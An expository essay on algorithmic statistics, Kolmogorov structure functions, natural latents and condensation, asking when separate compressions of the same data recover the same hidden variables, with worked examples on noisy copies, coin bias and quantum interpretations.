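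There are good reasons to treat the minimal sufficient statistic as "the" latent of a single string x. The statistic is a set that contains x, and x looks like a random choice from that set, so no pattern is left to explain. The string also nearly determines the statistic. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that computing any sufficient statistic from x*, the shortest program for x, takes only a constant number of extra bits.

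Sufficient statistics that are not minimal can separate a string's structure from its noise in different ways. For a random string of length n, one model might contain all strings with the same left half as the original, and another all strings with the same right half. The two models give equally short descriptions but have no information in common. Vereshchagin and Shen show that if the total description length falls steeply just before the minimal point, all the minimal models contain the same information, to within a multiple of log n bits.

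The number of ones is not the coin's bias, however, since anyone can count the ones in the record. Models can also be probability distributions instead of sets, and a distribution can specify a bias. The two kinds of model are equivalent only to within a multiple of log n bits. That margin is larger than the 2.7 bits of uncertainty about the bias when it is expressed in whole percentages, so the theory is too coarse to capture this uncertainty.

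### Why short descriptions fit well

A model can fit a string well and still give a long description. The usual measure of misfit is the randomness deficiency,

log |S| − K(x|S),

the number of bits by which x is easier to pick out of S than a typical member is. Among all 1,000-bit strings, the record with 600 ones has a deficiency of about 24 bits, because its surplus of ones makes it special. Among the strings with 600 ones, its deficiency is about zero.

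Let x and y be unrelated, patternless 1,000-bit strings. The set of all 1,000-bit strings except y fits x well, but specifying the set requires specifying y, so the two-part description wastes about 1,000 bits. In general, the excess length of a two-part description with model S equals the deficiency plus K(S|x), up to logarithmic terms. K(S|x) measures the information in the model that is unrelated to x.

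The main theorem of Vereshchagin and Vitányi is that minimising the length takes care of the fit as well. For any limit α on the complexity of the model, the set that gives the shortest two-part description also has the smallest deficiency available within that limit. Up to logarithmic terms,

smallest deficiency = α + h_x(α) − K(x).

This holds for every string, whereas guarantees in classical statistics usually hold only with high probability. It also holds even if the process that produced the data isn't among the models.

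The proof replaces wasteful models. Suppose S takes i bits to specify, has 2^j members, and has K(S|x) = k. Then x belongs to about 2^k sets of the same kind, since otherwise we could pick S out of a short list of sets that contain x. There are only about 2^i sets of this complexity. Vereshchagin and Shen show how to group the strings that belong to at least 2^k of them into about 2^(i−k) new sets of the same size. One of these new sets contains x, and specifying it takes about i − k bits. In the example with y, there are nearly 2^1000 equally good models, each leaving out a different string, and the set that leaves out nothing replaces them all.

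Vereshchagin and Shen illustrate the theorem's value with scientists competing to explain the same data. None can prove that their model fits, because no algorithm computes the deficiency. But each can supply a program that lists the members of a set S, and anyone can then add the program's length to log |S| and compare the totals.

### Strings with no simple model

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the structure function h_x(α) can take essentially any shape in which α + h_x(α) never increases, so it doesn't have to fall early. Some strings, called non-stochastic, therefore have no simple model that leaves only noise.

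One can construct such a string by avoiding all the simple models. Consider every set that takes at most 300,000 bits to specify and has at most 2^600,000 members. Together, these sets contain at most about 2^900,000 strings, so they leave out most million-bit strings. Let u be the alphabetically first million-bit string that is in none of these sets.

Someone who knew which program of at most 300,000 bits runs longest before halting could wait for it to finish, then collect all the sets and find u. So K(u) is only about 300,000. Yet in any model of at most 300,000 bits, specifying the position of u takes more than 600,000 bits. Models slightly more complex than this limit can describe u efficiently, but only by specifying u itself, so nearly all of the 300,000 bits in u's shortest description count as structure.

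The most extreme strings of this kind are called antistochastic. If you erase all but K(x) bits of such a string x, you can restore the erased bits from whichever ones remain, plus a few extra bits of information.

Vereshchagin and Shen call it a philosophical question whether non-stochastic strings occur in the real world. But under Solomonoff weights they are very improbable. The n-bit strings that lack a well-fitting model of about α bits have a total weight of at most 2^(−α), times a factor that grows only as a power of n. One explanation, which goes back to Levin, is that such strings contain about α bits of information about the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. The string u contains such information because finding it required knowing the slowest program. A simple random process has at most a tiny chance of producing a string with much information about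 any particular string fixed in advance.

### What happens to the missing original

Unless a state is one of the rare non-stochastic strings, its minimal sufficient statistic is at most a small multiple of log n bits long. That is too short to contain a large hidden quantity, even one that a short program might naturally use.

The two-part description of the ten noisy copies that states the original takes about 5,690 bits in total. Another description uses as its model the set of all groups of ten strings that disagree with one another about as much as these ten do. A short program can list this set, and giving the position of the ten copies in it takes about 5,690 bits. The totals are nearly equal, so the simpler set is the minimal sufficient statistic, and the original counts as noise.

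On this account, the structure of the ten copies is the rule that someone copied one string ten times with a flip rate of 0.1. The original string counts as noise, like the first 100 bits of the coin record, and we could move either into the model without changing the total. That seems wrong, because ten separate strings depend on the original. A theory that treats the state as one string cannot express this dependence, but a theory of latents shared by several strings can.

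### When the structure is information about halting

If a minimal sufficient statistic is large, the information in it may have nothing to do with x. Vereshchagin and Shen (2015) derive this in *Algorithmic statistics revisited* from a family of models they call canonical.

To construct these models, we run all programs in parallel and list every string of complexity at most m as it appears. We then write Ω_m, the number of strings on the finished list, as a sum of powers of two and cut the list into groups of those sizes. If there were 13 strings, the sum would be 8 + 4 + 1, and the groups would be the first 8 strings, the next 4 and the last 1. Whichever group contains x is a model of x.

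For every model of x, some canonical model is at least as simple and gives at least as short a two-part description, up to logarithmic terms. So a criterion based only on these two lengths can't rule out the canonical models, even though they look like poor explanations of anything.

To specify a group of 2^s strings on the list for m, we need the first m − s binary digits of Ω_m. These digits contain the same information as Ω_(m−s), the number of strings of complexity at most m − s. Someone who knows that number can run all programs of at most m − s bits until that many strings have appeared, and then knows that none of these programs will print a new one. This is information about which programs halt, and it is the same for every x.

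Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of an old recording with dust and scratches. If the minimal sufficient statistics of two unrelated recordings had the same complexity, they could contain the same information, namely a number about halting programs. Vereshchagin and Shen write that this "looks like a failure", since one might hope that the statistic would contain the music and leave the scratches as noise.

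*On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics* reaches a similar conclusion by a different route.

This 2009 paper proves that a minimal sufficient statistic is enough to solve the halting problem for programs up to a certain length. It also finds that the statistic can contain some noise unrelated to halting.

The objection does not apply to the coin record. The record's minimal sufficient statistic takes only 28 bits, and the claim that two models contain the same information allows an error of some multiple of log m bits, so any two models this small would satisfy it. The objection applies to non-stochastic strings, which have a large minimal sufficient statistic. An ordinary recording would more likely resemble the ten noisy copies, with a short general rule as its structure and the music itself among the noise bits.

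### Strong models

Vereshchagin and Shen respond by requiring a closer connection between the model and the string. A short program can find the canonical group of x by running the list until x appears. But the same program would run forever if given a string that never appears on the list. The total conditional complexity of a model given x is the length of the shortest program that computes the model from x and halts on every other input. A model is called strong if this length is small.

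The set of strings with 600 ones is a strong model, because a program that counts ones halts on every string. More generally, strong models are essentially those that come from a simple way of sorting all strings into separate groups, such as by number of ones.

A theorem by Milovanov, which Vereshchagin and Shen present, shows that the condition can separate natural models from canonical ones. For example, a million-bit string might have an antistochastic first half with a complexity of 250,000 and a random second half unrelated to the first. A natural model is the set of all million-bit strings with the same first half. It takes 250,000 bits to specify and leaves 500,000 bits of noise. This model is strong, but for long enough strings built this way, no canonical model of similar complexity and size is strong.

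Strong models also make the minimal sufficient statistic easier to interpret. Suppose we have removed only part of the noise from x and have a sufficient statistic that isn't minimal. If a strong minimal sufficient statistic exists, a short program that always halts can compute it from that statistic, without using x.

Requiring strong models only partly solves the problem, because some strings have no useful strong models. For example, some strings of 900,000 bits and complexity 600,000 have a sufficient statistic of 300,000 bits. But every strong model of such a string misses that combination of complexity and size by nearly 300,000 bits, even if the program that computes the model from x is allowed to be 300,000 bits long. The requirement also doesn't put the original of the ten noisy copies back into the structure, because the short rule about copying is also a strong model.

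### How much excess length to allow

Since K(x) is exact only up to a constant, any definition of a sufficient statistic has to allow some excess length, and how much it allows affects what counts as structure.

Suppose a record of a million flips has 300,000 ones in its first half and 310,000 in its second, with no other pattern.

| Model | Bits for the set | Bits for the position | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
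| All strings of this length | 30 | 1,000,000 | 35,485 |
| Those with 610,000 ones | 50 | 964,789 | 294 |
| Those with the right number of ones in each half | 68 | 964,477 | 0 |

If we allow an excess of 100 bits, the difference between the halves is part of the structure. At 1,000 bits, the simplest acceptable model includes only the total number of ones, and the difference becomes noise. At 40,000, even the surplus of ones is noise. With a large excess, we can also accept values that the data leave uncertain, such as an original for the two noisy copies.

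Moshe Koppel's definition of sophistication makes the allowance explicit and uses programs that halt on every input instead of sets. For an allowance of c bits, the sophistication of x is the length of the shortest such program that prints x from some input, where the program and input together take at most K(x) + c bits. A typical string of coin flips has high complexity but almost no sophistication, because a short program can print it by copying its input.

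The program must halt on every input. Otherwise the universal machine's own interpreter would count as a model of every string, with the string's shortest program as its input, and everything would be classed as noise. Sophistication gives the same trade-off as Kolmogorov's structure function, up to logarithmic terms.

For some strings, a small change in the allowance greatly changes what counts as structure, and no general method can locate the line between structure and noise. Vereshchagin and Shen report that no algorithm, even given both the string x and K(x), can find roughly where the excess drops from a tenth of the string's length n to a few multiples of log n.

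### Minimum description length

Statisticians who want to use these ideas have to replace K(S) with something they can compute. In the method that Jorma Rissanen called minimum description length, they choose a family of models in advance, along with a code for the models' parameters. They then select the parameters θ that minimise

L(θ) − log P(x|θ),

where L(θ) is the number of bits the code uses for θ. For the 1,000 flips with 600 ones and a code for biases in whole percentages, the method selects a bias of 0.60, with a total of about 978 bits.

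*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* states the ideal version of the principle, which gives every hypothesis its universal probability instead of one the statistician chooses. This version would find any computable pattern, such as the binary digits of pi, which a statistician who considered only coin biases would treat as noise.

In return, the practical version avoids the canonical models, because a statistician has no reason to include them in the family. It can also recover variables that the ideal version discards. Vereshchagin and Shen discuss messages sent through a channel that flips some bits. A natural family for this case is the set of Hamming balls, each containing all strings that differ from a central string in at most a given number of places. They report that, for this family too, the best achievable fit and the shortest two-part description go together, though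 the proof is harder.

For the ten noisy copies, a suitable ball is centred on the original written ten times and has a radius of about 1,000 flips. Specifying the ball takes about 1,000 bits, and specifying the position of the copies inside it takes about 4,690 more. A ball with a simple centre, such as a string of zeros, would have to be so large that specifying the position would take nearly 10,000 bits. The shortest description within this family therefore includes an original, which becomes part of the structure because the statistician allowed only models that have a centre.

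## When do two good compressions contain the same hidden variables?

Kolmogorov's theory counts the missing original as noise because it treats the ten noisy copies as one long string. If we keep the copies separate, we can ask what information they share. Wentworth and Lorell use this idea to work out when two people who compress the same data must arrive at the same hidden variables.

One puzzle involves a customer and a bartender who are both Solomonoff inductors. The customer doesn't know the local drinks, so he points at someone else's glass and asks for "one of those". The bartender points at a picture on the menu, the customer confirms, and the drink that arrives is what he expected. Pointing twice gives them very little evidence about each other's categories. If the bartender had sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour, the customer could have asked for something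 blue and received something pink.

Two inductors could compress the same data equally well and still sort the drinks quite differently, so short description lengths alone don't explain why they would agree. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions which ensure that any two hidden variables satisfying them are essentially the same.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose the data consist of n strings x1, …, xn, one for each drink. A latent is a string Λ that comes with a separate noise string φi for each observation, and a fixed machine prints xi when given Λ and φi. There are two conditions:

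- Mediation to within ε bits: Λ, φ1, …, φn together are at most ε bits longer than the shortest strings of this form that yield all n observations.
- Redundancy to within ε′ bits: for each i separately, Λ and φi together are at most ε′ bits longer than the shortest pair that yields xi.

Mediation counts the length of Λ once for the whole set, while redundancy counts it again for every observation. Either condition is easy to meet alone. Mediation holds if Λ is a shortest program for all the data and each φi is just the number i. Redundancy holds if Λ is empty and each φi is a shortest program for xi.

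A latent Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation requires Λ to contain whatever two or more observations share, because otherwise several noise strings would have to repeat it. Redundancy excludes anything that some observation lacks, because those bits would be wasted in describing that observation.

The main theorem compares two latents for the same observations. If Λ satisfies mediation to within ε bits and Λ′ satisfies redundancy to within ε′ bits, then

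K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where x is all the observations together. So a short program can compute Λ′ from Λ.

Two observations are enough to see why. Let k be K(Λ′|Λ), and ignore logarithmic terms.

1. By redundancy, a near-shortest description of x1 contains Λ′. Describing x1 and Λ′ together therefore takes at most ε′ bits more than describing x1, so by the chain rule K(Λ′|x1) is at most ε′. The same is true of x2.
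2. By mediation, someone who has Λ can save at most ε bits by describing x1 and x2 together instead of separately. A larger saving would shorten a description that is already within ε bits of the shortest.
3. One way to describe them together is to specify Λ′ first, which takes k bits. Each observation nearly determines Λ′, so knowing Λ′ shortens the description of each by at least k − ε′ bits. The net saving is at least k − 2ε′ bits.
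4. This saving can't exceed ε, so k is at most ε + 2ε′.

If Λ is a natural latent, a short program can therefore compute it from any latent that mediates, and can compute any redundant latent from Λ. This makes Λ the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. Given two natural latents for the same observations, a short program can compute either one from the other. They contain the same information, but it may be encoded differently, as in the original of the noisy copies and the version with its 0s and 1s swapped.

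A natural latent for ten observations is also natural for any two of them. Two of the observations can't share information that the other eight lack, because mediation means that the latent contains any information they share, and redundancy means that all ten observations contain whatever is in the latent.

### Serving the drink

The simplest version of the puzzle involves a bar that serves only vodka. The customer and the bartender have both seen many shots, and each has found a natural latent for them. When the bartender pours another, he in effect combines his latent with fresh noise. The customer's latent contains nearly the same information, so it describes the new shot almost as briefly as the bartender's does, and the customer isn't surprised.

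With several kinds of drink, the customer and the bartender also have to agree on which drinks belong together. Suppose one latent is natural for drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7, another for 3 and 4, and a third for 6 and 8, and that drinks from different groups share no information. Then there is only one way to sort them, because two drinks belong in the same group exactly when they share information. The customer and the bartender therefore find the same three groups, and then the same latent for each.

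Real drinks don't fit this example exactly, because every drink is a liquid in a container, so all eight share some information. Wentworth and Lorell answer that both people already know what drinks have in common, and that the conditions apply to the information left after accounting for that knowledge. But then the two people must share the background knowledge as well, and Wentworth and Lorell only guess that natural latents organise most of it.

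They also assume that both people have already divided the room into the same individual drinks, which they admit is a serious simplification. The conditions don't account for what people want. For example, a customer who avoids alcohol may sort the whole menu only by whether each drink contains it.

### Existence and error terms

The theorem doesn't prove that any strings have a natural latent, and Wentworth and Lorell give no worked example. For a simple artificial one, suppose every observation consists of the same 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 random bits unique to that observation. The shared 1,000 bits meet both conditions to within the number of bits needed for instructions and string lengths.

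A complex program run on several random inputs isn't always a natural latent for its outputs. It can be one only if someone could recover it from each output. Suppose the program contains a random 1,000-bit key and flips each input bit where the key has a 1. Its outputs are then unrelated random strings, and stating the key wastes 1,000 bits.

The O-notation also omits constants, and the bound as stated doesn't specify whether they depend only on the machine or also on the number of observations. Numbering n observations already takes about n log n bits, so the theorem is most useful when the observations are a few long strings.

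### The noisy copies again

Suppose each of the ten copies is one observation. The original meets the mediation condition to within about 2.7 bits, which is the uncertainty about the original that remains after seeing all ten copies. But describing one copy takes 1,469 bits if we state the original and then the flips, and only 1,000 bits if we state the copy directly, so the original misses the redundancy condition by 469 bits. With these gaps, ε + 2ε′ is about 941 bits, which barely restricts a 1,000-bit string.

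Two people could choose quite different latents here. If there are only two copies, one person might use the original and the other the first copy. The first copy mediates perfectly, since a program can state it and then list how the second copy differs. But someone who has the first copy still needs 469 bits to specify the original.

Now suppose there are more copies and each observation is a block of them. The table gives the average gaps, in bits, for a world with two blocks.

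| Copies in each block | Mediation gap | Redundancy gap | ε + 2ε′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 469 | 1,196 |
| 2 | 78 | 258 | 594 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 43 | 89 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 2.7 | 5.4 |

With ten copies in each block, the original is a good approximate natural latent. Any latent that accounts equally well for what the blocks share must determine the original to within about 5 bits, plus the logarithmic terms. Those terms probably matter more than the gaps, because log K(x) is about 13 bits for these twenty copies and its constant is unknown.

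So the original is noise when we treat the state as one string, but a shared hidden variable when we divide the state into two blocks. The theorem assumes that both people divide the state in the same way.

Redundancy also means that someone with a single observation needs only about ε′ more bits to specify a natural latent's value. The theorem therefore guarantees agreement only about variables that the data nearly determine. It gives no such guarantee for an original that has only two copies and 258 bits of uncertainty.

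### Shared information that nobody can extract

Describing two noisy copies together saves about 320 bits, but those 320 bits generally can't be written down as a separate string that either copy would determine. Péter Gács and János Körner proved this in 1973. They defined common information as the most information that two people can extract when each sees only one of two related variables and both must get the same answer.

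For two noisy copies, this quantity is zero. Any string could be a noisy copy of any other, if only with a tiny probability, so if two people must always get the same answer, it can't depend on which strings they have. Gács and Körner showed that even if we allow a small chance of disagreement, the number of bits the two people can extract, as a fraction of the copies' length, goes to zero as the copies get longer.

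Even a single shared bit is hard to obtain. Suppose two people each have one copy and want to agree on the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Hans Witsenhausen's work from 1975 implies that they will disagree at least 18% of the time, whatever the question. They reach this minimum by asking whether the bit at a particular position is 1. If they ask whether 1s outnumber 0s in the whole copy, they disagree about 28% of the time.

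With three observations, a natural latent can fail to exist even without noise. Let two observations be unrelated random strings of 1,000 bits, and let the third mark the positions where they differ. Any two strings determine the third, so describing all three together takes about 2,000 bits. But no two strings share any information, so a redundant latent must be nearly empty. Given an empty latent, describing each string separately takes 3,000 bits in total, so mediation fails by about 1,000 bits.

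In 1975, Aaron Wyner proposed another measure of common information, which corresponds to mediation instead of redundancy. It is the least information a variable can carry about two observations while making them independent once it is known. For the two noisy copies, this minimum is about 742 bits. The original achieves it, carrying 742 bits of information about the copies because it is 1,000 bits long and they leave 258 bits of uncertainty about it.

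The same two copies therefore have 0, 320 or 742 bits in common, depending on the definition. The saving from joint description is always at least Gács and Körner's measure and at most Wyner's. All three are equal if and only if there is an exact natural latent. For two blocks of ten copies, the saving is about 995 bits and Wyner's measure is at most 1,000, so they are nearly equal. Gács and Körner's measure is still zero because any pair of blocks is possible, so the natural latent is only approximate.

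### Two people with the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a theorem about probabilities that explains why agreement requires redundancy. Alice and Bob have models that give the same probabilities to two observations but may use different latents. The observations are independent given either person's latent. A latent is redundant if either observation alone determines it, or leaves it with at most a few bits of entropy. The theorem concerns when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's without knowing which latent Bob uses.

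Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's exactly when hers is a natural latent. If it is natural, any mediator determines it, by the argument given for strings. The converse holds because Bob can use the first observation as his latent, as in the example of the first noisy copy, or the second. Alice's latent must be a function of whichever he chooses, so each observation must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. The same argument works for strings, up to logarithmic terms.

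An exact natural latent exists only if some function of one observation always equals some function of the other, and the observations are independent once this shared value is known. This requirement is strict, and Wentworth and Lorell say the interesting cases in practice are usually approximate.

They calculate the error for a coin with an unknown bias, where all biases are equally likely beforehand. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. One batch nearly always reveals the other's majority side unless the bias is close to one half, and on average it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that side. By the theorem, the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits, and a more careful calculation reduces this to 0.058. The majority side works better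 here than it did for the noisy copies because Carol's coin may be far from fair, while the copies' 0s and 1s are always nearly balanced.

The bias is a less clear case. If a batch of 1,000 flips contains 600 heads, about 2.7 bits of uncertainty remain about the bias rounded to the nearest percent. Coarser rounding would improve redundancy by reducing that uncertainty, but it would worsen mediation because the two batches would then share information that the rounded bias leaves out.

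An earlier version of the theory allowed the latent to stay uncertain, as long as each observation gave nearly as much information about it as all of them did together. A coin's bias, stated precisely, nearly meets this condition, because a second batch of 1,000 flips adds only about half a bit of information about it. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that if an approximate latent of this looser kind exists, so does one that the observations nearly determine. The exact case is easy, but they later found a fatal flaw in their proof of the approximate case and now describe that problem as open.

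Their error bound also grows with the number of observations. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, they recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two observations, which has the same effect as grouping the noisy copies into blocks.

Scientists could use the theorem to check whether a concept is likely to survive without knowing what the next theory will be. If an old theory's variable is a natural latent for two parts of the world, any later theory that makes the same predictions about them and fully explains their connection must determine that variable. But the theorem requires a probability distribution over the observations that both people accept. The version for strings needs only the strings, which makes it a better fit for a single universe state, though its logarithmic terms can obscure small gaps.

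### Condensation

A natural latent concerns all the chosen observations at once. Real data usually contain some information common to all the observations and some common only to small groups. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows a separate latent for every group of observations and scores the whole arrangement by how easily one can answer questions with it. Answering a question about some observations requires reading every latent that contributes to any of them. The score for that question is the number of bits read, and it is perfect if it equals the entropy of those observations.

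*Elementary Condensation* illustrates the score with three words. A fair coin picks the topic, animals or tools. Each word is then chosen at random from that topic's two words (cat and dog, or hammer and saw). The data contain 4 bits, one for the topic and one for each word. The table gives the number of bits someone must read to answer questions about different words.

| Arrangement | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
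|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one latent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Putting everything in one latent is as short as filing the topic under all three words, so total length can't distinguish the two arrangements. They differ when someone asks about a single word, because that person shouldn't have to read about the other two. Condensation therefore gives a reason to separate a description into meaningful parts, which compression alone doesn't.

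*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* gives a larger example with 36 points in a plane. The points form four clusters of roughly the same shape, which belong to two groups. A model that predicts each point from the earlier ones gets a perfect score on a question about all 36 points but very bad scores on questions about most smaller sets. A model with separate latents for the shared shape, the group centres and the cluster centres scores much better on those smaller sets.

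A perfect score on every question requires each observation to determine all the latents that contribute to it. It also requires a particular pattern of independence among the latents, in which broader latents account for whatever narrower ones have in common. If two arrangements both score perfectly, then for any group of observations, the group's latent and the latents for all larger groups that include it together determine the corresponding latents in the other arrangement. Individual latents may still differ, because the two arrangements can divide the information differently between levels.

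According to the same summary, any approximate natural latent can be turned into an approximate condensation with about twice the error, so the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensations. Conversely, for any group of observations, a condensation yields a weaker kind of natural latent that can be recovered from all but one of the observations. It yields an ordinary natural latent only if smaller parts of the group share almost nothing further among themselves.

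Perfect condensations, like natural latents, don't always exist. The two random strings and the record of their differences have neither, for the same reason. If the original of the noisy copies has its own latent, answering a question about a single copy still takes 469 bits too many.

*Research directions in condensation* describes a looser standard, almost perfect condensation. It requires only that any sufficiently large share of the observations a latent affects nearly determine that latent. The original of the ten noisy copies comes closer to meeting this standard, since any five copies determine it to within about 43 bits, without being grouped into blocks first. If two arrangements meet the standard, and the latents within each affect clearly different sets of observations, the latents of the two arrangements should match one to one. If those sets are not clearly different, each latent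 in either arrangement should be determined by a few latents in the other.

A random walk, which moves one step up or down at each moment, shows why a perfect match may be too much to expect. One set of latents might give the walk's position at the halfway point, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another set, equally good, could cut the walk at other points. The two sets need not share any positions, but a few positions from one give a good estimate of any position in the other. *Research directions in condensation* leaves open whether anyone can prove a stronger form of agreement for this case. It also calls for less artificial examples of almost perfect condensation and describes several choices in the definition as somewhat arbitrary.

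The version of condensation for individual strings is less developed. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a main program that can look up separate strings in a list. The score for part of the data is the length of what remains after deleting the strings that part doesn't need. This works for an image of two red squares, where one string can describe red squares in general and two others the particular squares.

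It fails for a random string in which 70% of the bits are 1s. Ideally, the main program would state the 70%, and each bit would have its own short string. But a separate string takes at least 1 bit, while each of these bits carries only about 0.88 bits of information, so the saving from knowing the 70% disappears. Grouping the bits would recover the saving, but answering a question about one bit would then require reading its whole group. One proposed remedy is to have the main program assign a probability to each possible string and use −log of that probability as the string's length.

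Little evidence exists so far about whether separate attempts at condensing real data agree. *Elementary Condensation* uses the score to compare ways of extracting features from small language models, including GPT-2, and the ranking depends on the kind of structure in the text. It doesn't test whether two arrangements that both score well contain the same latents. Researchers could test this by training the same feature extractor twice from different random starting points and comparing the results.

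## Do the programming language and limits on computing decide which hidden variables appear?

Two people who use the same machine and find natural latents for the same observations end up with the same information. If they use different programming languages, the invariance theorem keeps the lengths of their shortest descriptions within a constant c of each other, but it doesn't limit how differently the programs work inside. The probabilities of hidden values can depend on length differences of a few bits, which are usually far smaller than c.

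For the coin that landed heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, a language that uses the same number of bits for every whole percentage makes a program with a bias of 0.65 7.8 bits longer than one with a bias of 0.60, so 0.60 has about 220 times the weight. Another language might assume a bias of 0.65 unless the program overrides it, which takes 10 bits. The program with 0.60 is then 2.2 bits longer than the one with 0.65, and 0.65 has almost five times the weight. The 10 extra bits shift the odds toward 0.65 by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024.

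After 10,000 flips with the same share of heads, the data favour 0.60 by 78 bits, and the second language's bias hardly matters. But a translator between two real programming languages would probably take thousands of bits, so the theorem alone allows much larger reversals.

The theorem gives more protection against the choice of language when there are many possible hidden values. If translating a program between two languages adds at most c bits and leaves its hidden values readable, the weight of any value changes by a factor of at most 2^c, and so does the total weight of all values. A value's probability can therefore rise by a factor of at most 2^(2c). A million-bit original with ten noisy copies has about 1,500 ties, so in a language that treats 0s and 1s alike, each way of settling them has a probability of about 2^(−1500). If c is 100, no such change of language can raise that above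 2^(−1300), and at least 1,300 of the 1,500 bits of uncertainty remain.

This argument assumes that c is fixed before anyone sees the string. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that if two machines are chosen in advance, the difference in complexity per bit disappears as the string grows. But if the string is chosen first, the difference between two machines chosen afterwards can be "literally anything". A universe state is one particular string, so someone who had already read it could design a language with any original built in.

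### Arbitrary choices inside a program

Some hidden values are conventions. Soares (2022), in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, gives the example of a program that draws a three-dimensional scene. The program has to put the origin of its coordinates somewhere, such as the centre of the room or a corner. The origin never appears in the picture, but the program uses it to draw every object, so it looks like a hidden variable.

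Suppose there are 1,024 possible origins and stating one takes 10 bits. If all the programs are the same length, 10 bits of uncertainty remain about the origin. A second language could use 1 bit to select a default corner, or 11 bits to state any other origin. That corner would then have about half the total weight, and the uncertainty would fall to about 6 bits without any new information about the room.

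Soares argues that such choices shouldn't count towards complexity, because the 1,024 programs together have as much weight as one program that is 10 bits shorter. He thinks the laws of physics involve many choices of this kind, though he calls his grasp of the relevant physics tenuous. Reviewers of his essay noted that specialists already knew the general point about adding up weights. Adding them up removes the penalty for choosing an origin, but it doesn't make any one origin the right one.

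### The dispute about quantum mechanics

People have long argued over which interpretation of quantum mechanics gives the shorter program, even though the programs agree on everything anyone observes. In the Copenhagen interpretation, at least as its critics present it, a measurement makes the wave function collapse at random to a single outcome. In the many-worlds interpretation, the wave function never collapses, and every outcome occurs in some branch. Supporters of many-worlds often argue that their program is shorter because it doesn't need a rule for collapse.

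Critics reply that this program prints every branch, while the physicist's data come from only one. To print just her data, the program also has to specify her branch. Suppose she makes 1,000 measurements, each with a 0.9 chance of a particular result, and gets that result 900 times. The collapse program uses about 470 bits to specify the outcomes, and the many-worlds program uses about the same number to specify the branch, provided it also contains the rule that gives branches their probabilities. If it numbered the branches without using that rule, it would need 1,000 bits.

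The remaining difference is between a rule for collapse and a rule for picking out a branch, and its size depends on the language. A third interpretation, David Bohm's, gives particles definite positions at all times, and a program for it could put the same 470 bits into the starting positions. Physicists do call those positions hidden variables. So the same bits can record the results of chance, identify a branch or give the particles' starting positions, depending on the interpretation.

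The comparison changes if the universe state is the whole wave function. The many-worlds program can then print the state without specifying a branch, while the collapse program doesn't print it. Choosing what counts as the universe state may therefore amount to choosing between the interpretations.

### Locating the observer

The critics' reply applies to any attempt to explain one observer's data by describing a whole world. A very short program prints every 1,000-bit string, including the record of any 1,000 flips, but specifying where that record is in the list takes 1,000 bits. Hutter (2009) argues in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* that theories which postulate ever larger worlds eventually lose all predictive power for this reason. He proposes adding a description of how to find the observer in the world. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy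 of Mind* (2014) states that one should then minimise the sum of the two lengths instead of the length of the theory alone.

A person compressing her own data may therefore need different hidden variables from a person compressing the universe state. An observer in the toy world who sees only one of the ten noisy copies could use the 5,690-bit description of the whole world and add about 3 bits to specify which copy is hers. But writing out her copy directly takes only 1,000 bits, and that description doesn't contain the original. The world's hidden variables appear in her shortest description only if describing the world and her place in it takes fewer bits than describing what she sees directly.

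Her location is a hidden variable, but the whole state can be compressed without specifying it. If the state contained two observers with identical experiences, she could know every bit of the state and still not know which observer she was. If their locations took 20 and 23 bits to describe, the Solomonoff weights would make her eight times as likely to be the first. A language with different coordinates could reverse those odds.

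Cosmologists face a version of this problem with Boltzmann brains, beings that arise from random fluctuations in some models of the universe. *Law without law* (2017) asks whether we can rule those models out because we don't have the strange experiences such a being would have. It takes the controversy over this question as a sign that nobody has a conclusively coherent approach.

### The dilemma for Solomonoff prediction

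Philosophers have mostly discussed the choice of language as a problem for prediction. After ten 0s, most people expect another 0. In an ordinary language, the program that prints 0s forever is shorter than the one that prints ten 0s and then 1s. But *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains that a "gruesome" language could make the second program shorter. The name comes from Nelson Goodman's invented colour grue, which describes things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. A separate objection is that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff weights.

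Defenders answer the first objection by arguing that the predictions converge. For any two Solomonoff priors, each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 then implies that two people who start with different Solomonoff priors will almost surely come to agree as they see more data. Defenders answer the second objection by arguing that one can approximate the weights, for example by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time.

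Neth argues that defenders can't rely on both replies at once. A usable approximation has to be a computable probability distribution, and Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every such distribution misses some simple pattern. A program can build this pattern one bit at a time by computing the probability that the approximation gives to the next bit being 1, then writing down the less likely bit, or 0 if there is a tie. The approximation gives the first n bits of the pattern a probability of at most 2^(−n). For an approximation that treats every bit as a fair coin toss, the pattern is a string of 0s.

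Two approximations can miss different patterns, and then the theorem no longer guarantees that they will agree. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart later showed that there can even be a positive probability that shared evidence moves the two towards maximal disagreement. One could accept only approximations that are sure to converge, but they would all have to exclude some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid.

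A defender might say that her real prior is the uncomputable one and that she uses the approximation only to calculate with it, but Neth doubts that any physical agent could have such a prior. The dilemma also applies to hidden variables, because anyone who searches for short programs in practice has to stop at some point. The variables she finds will depend on her search method as well as her programming language.

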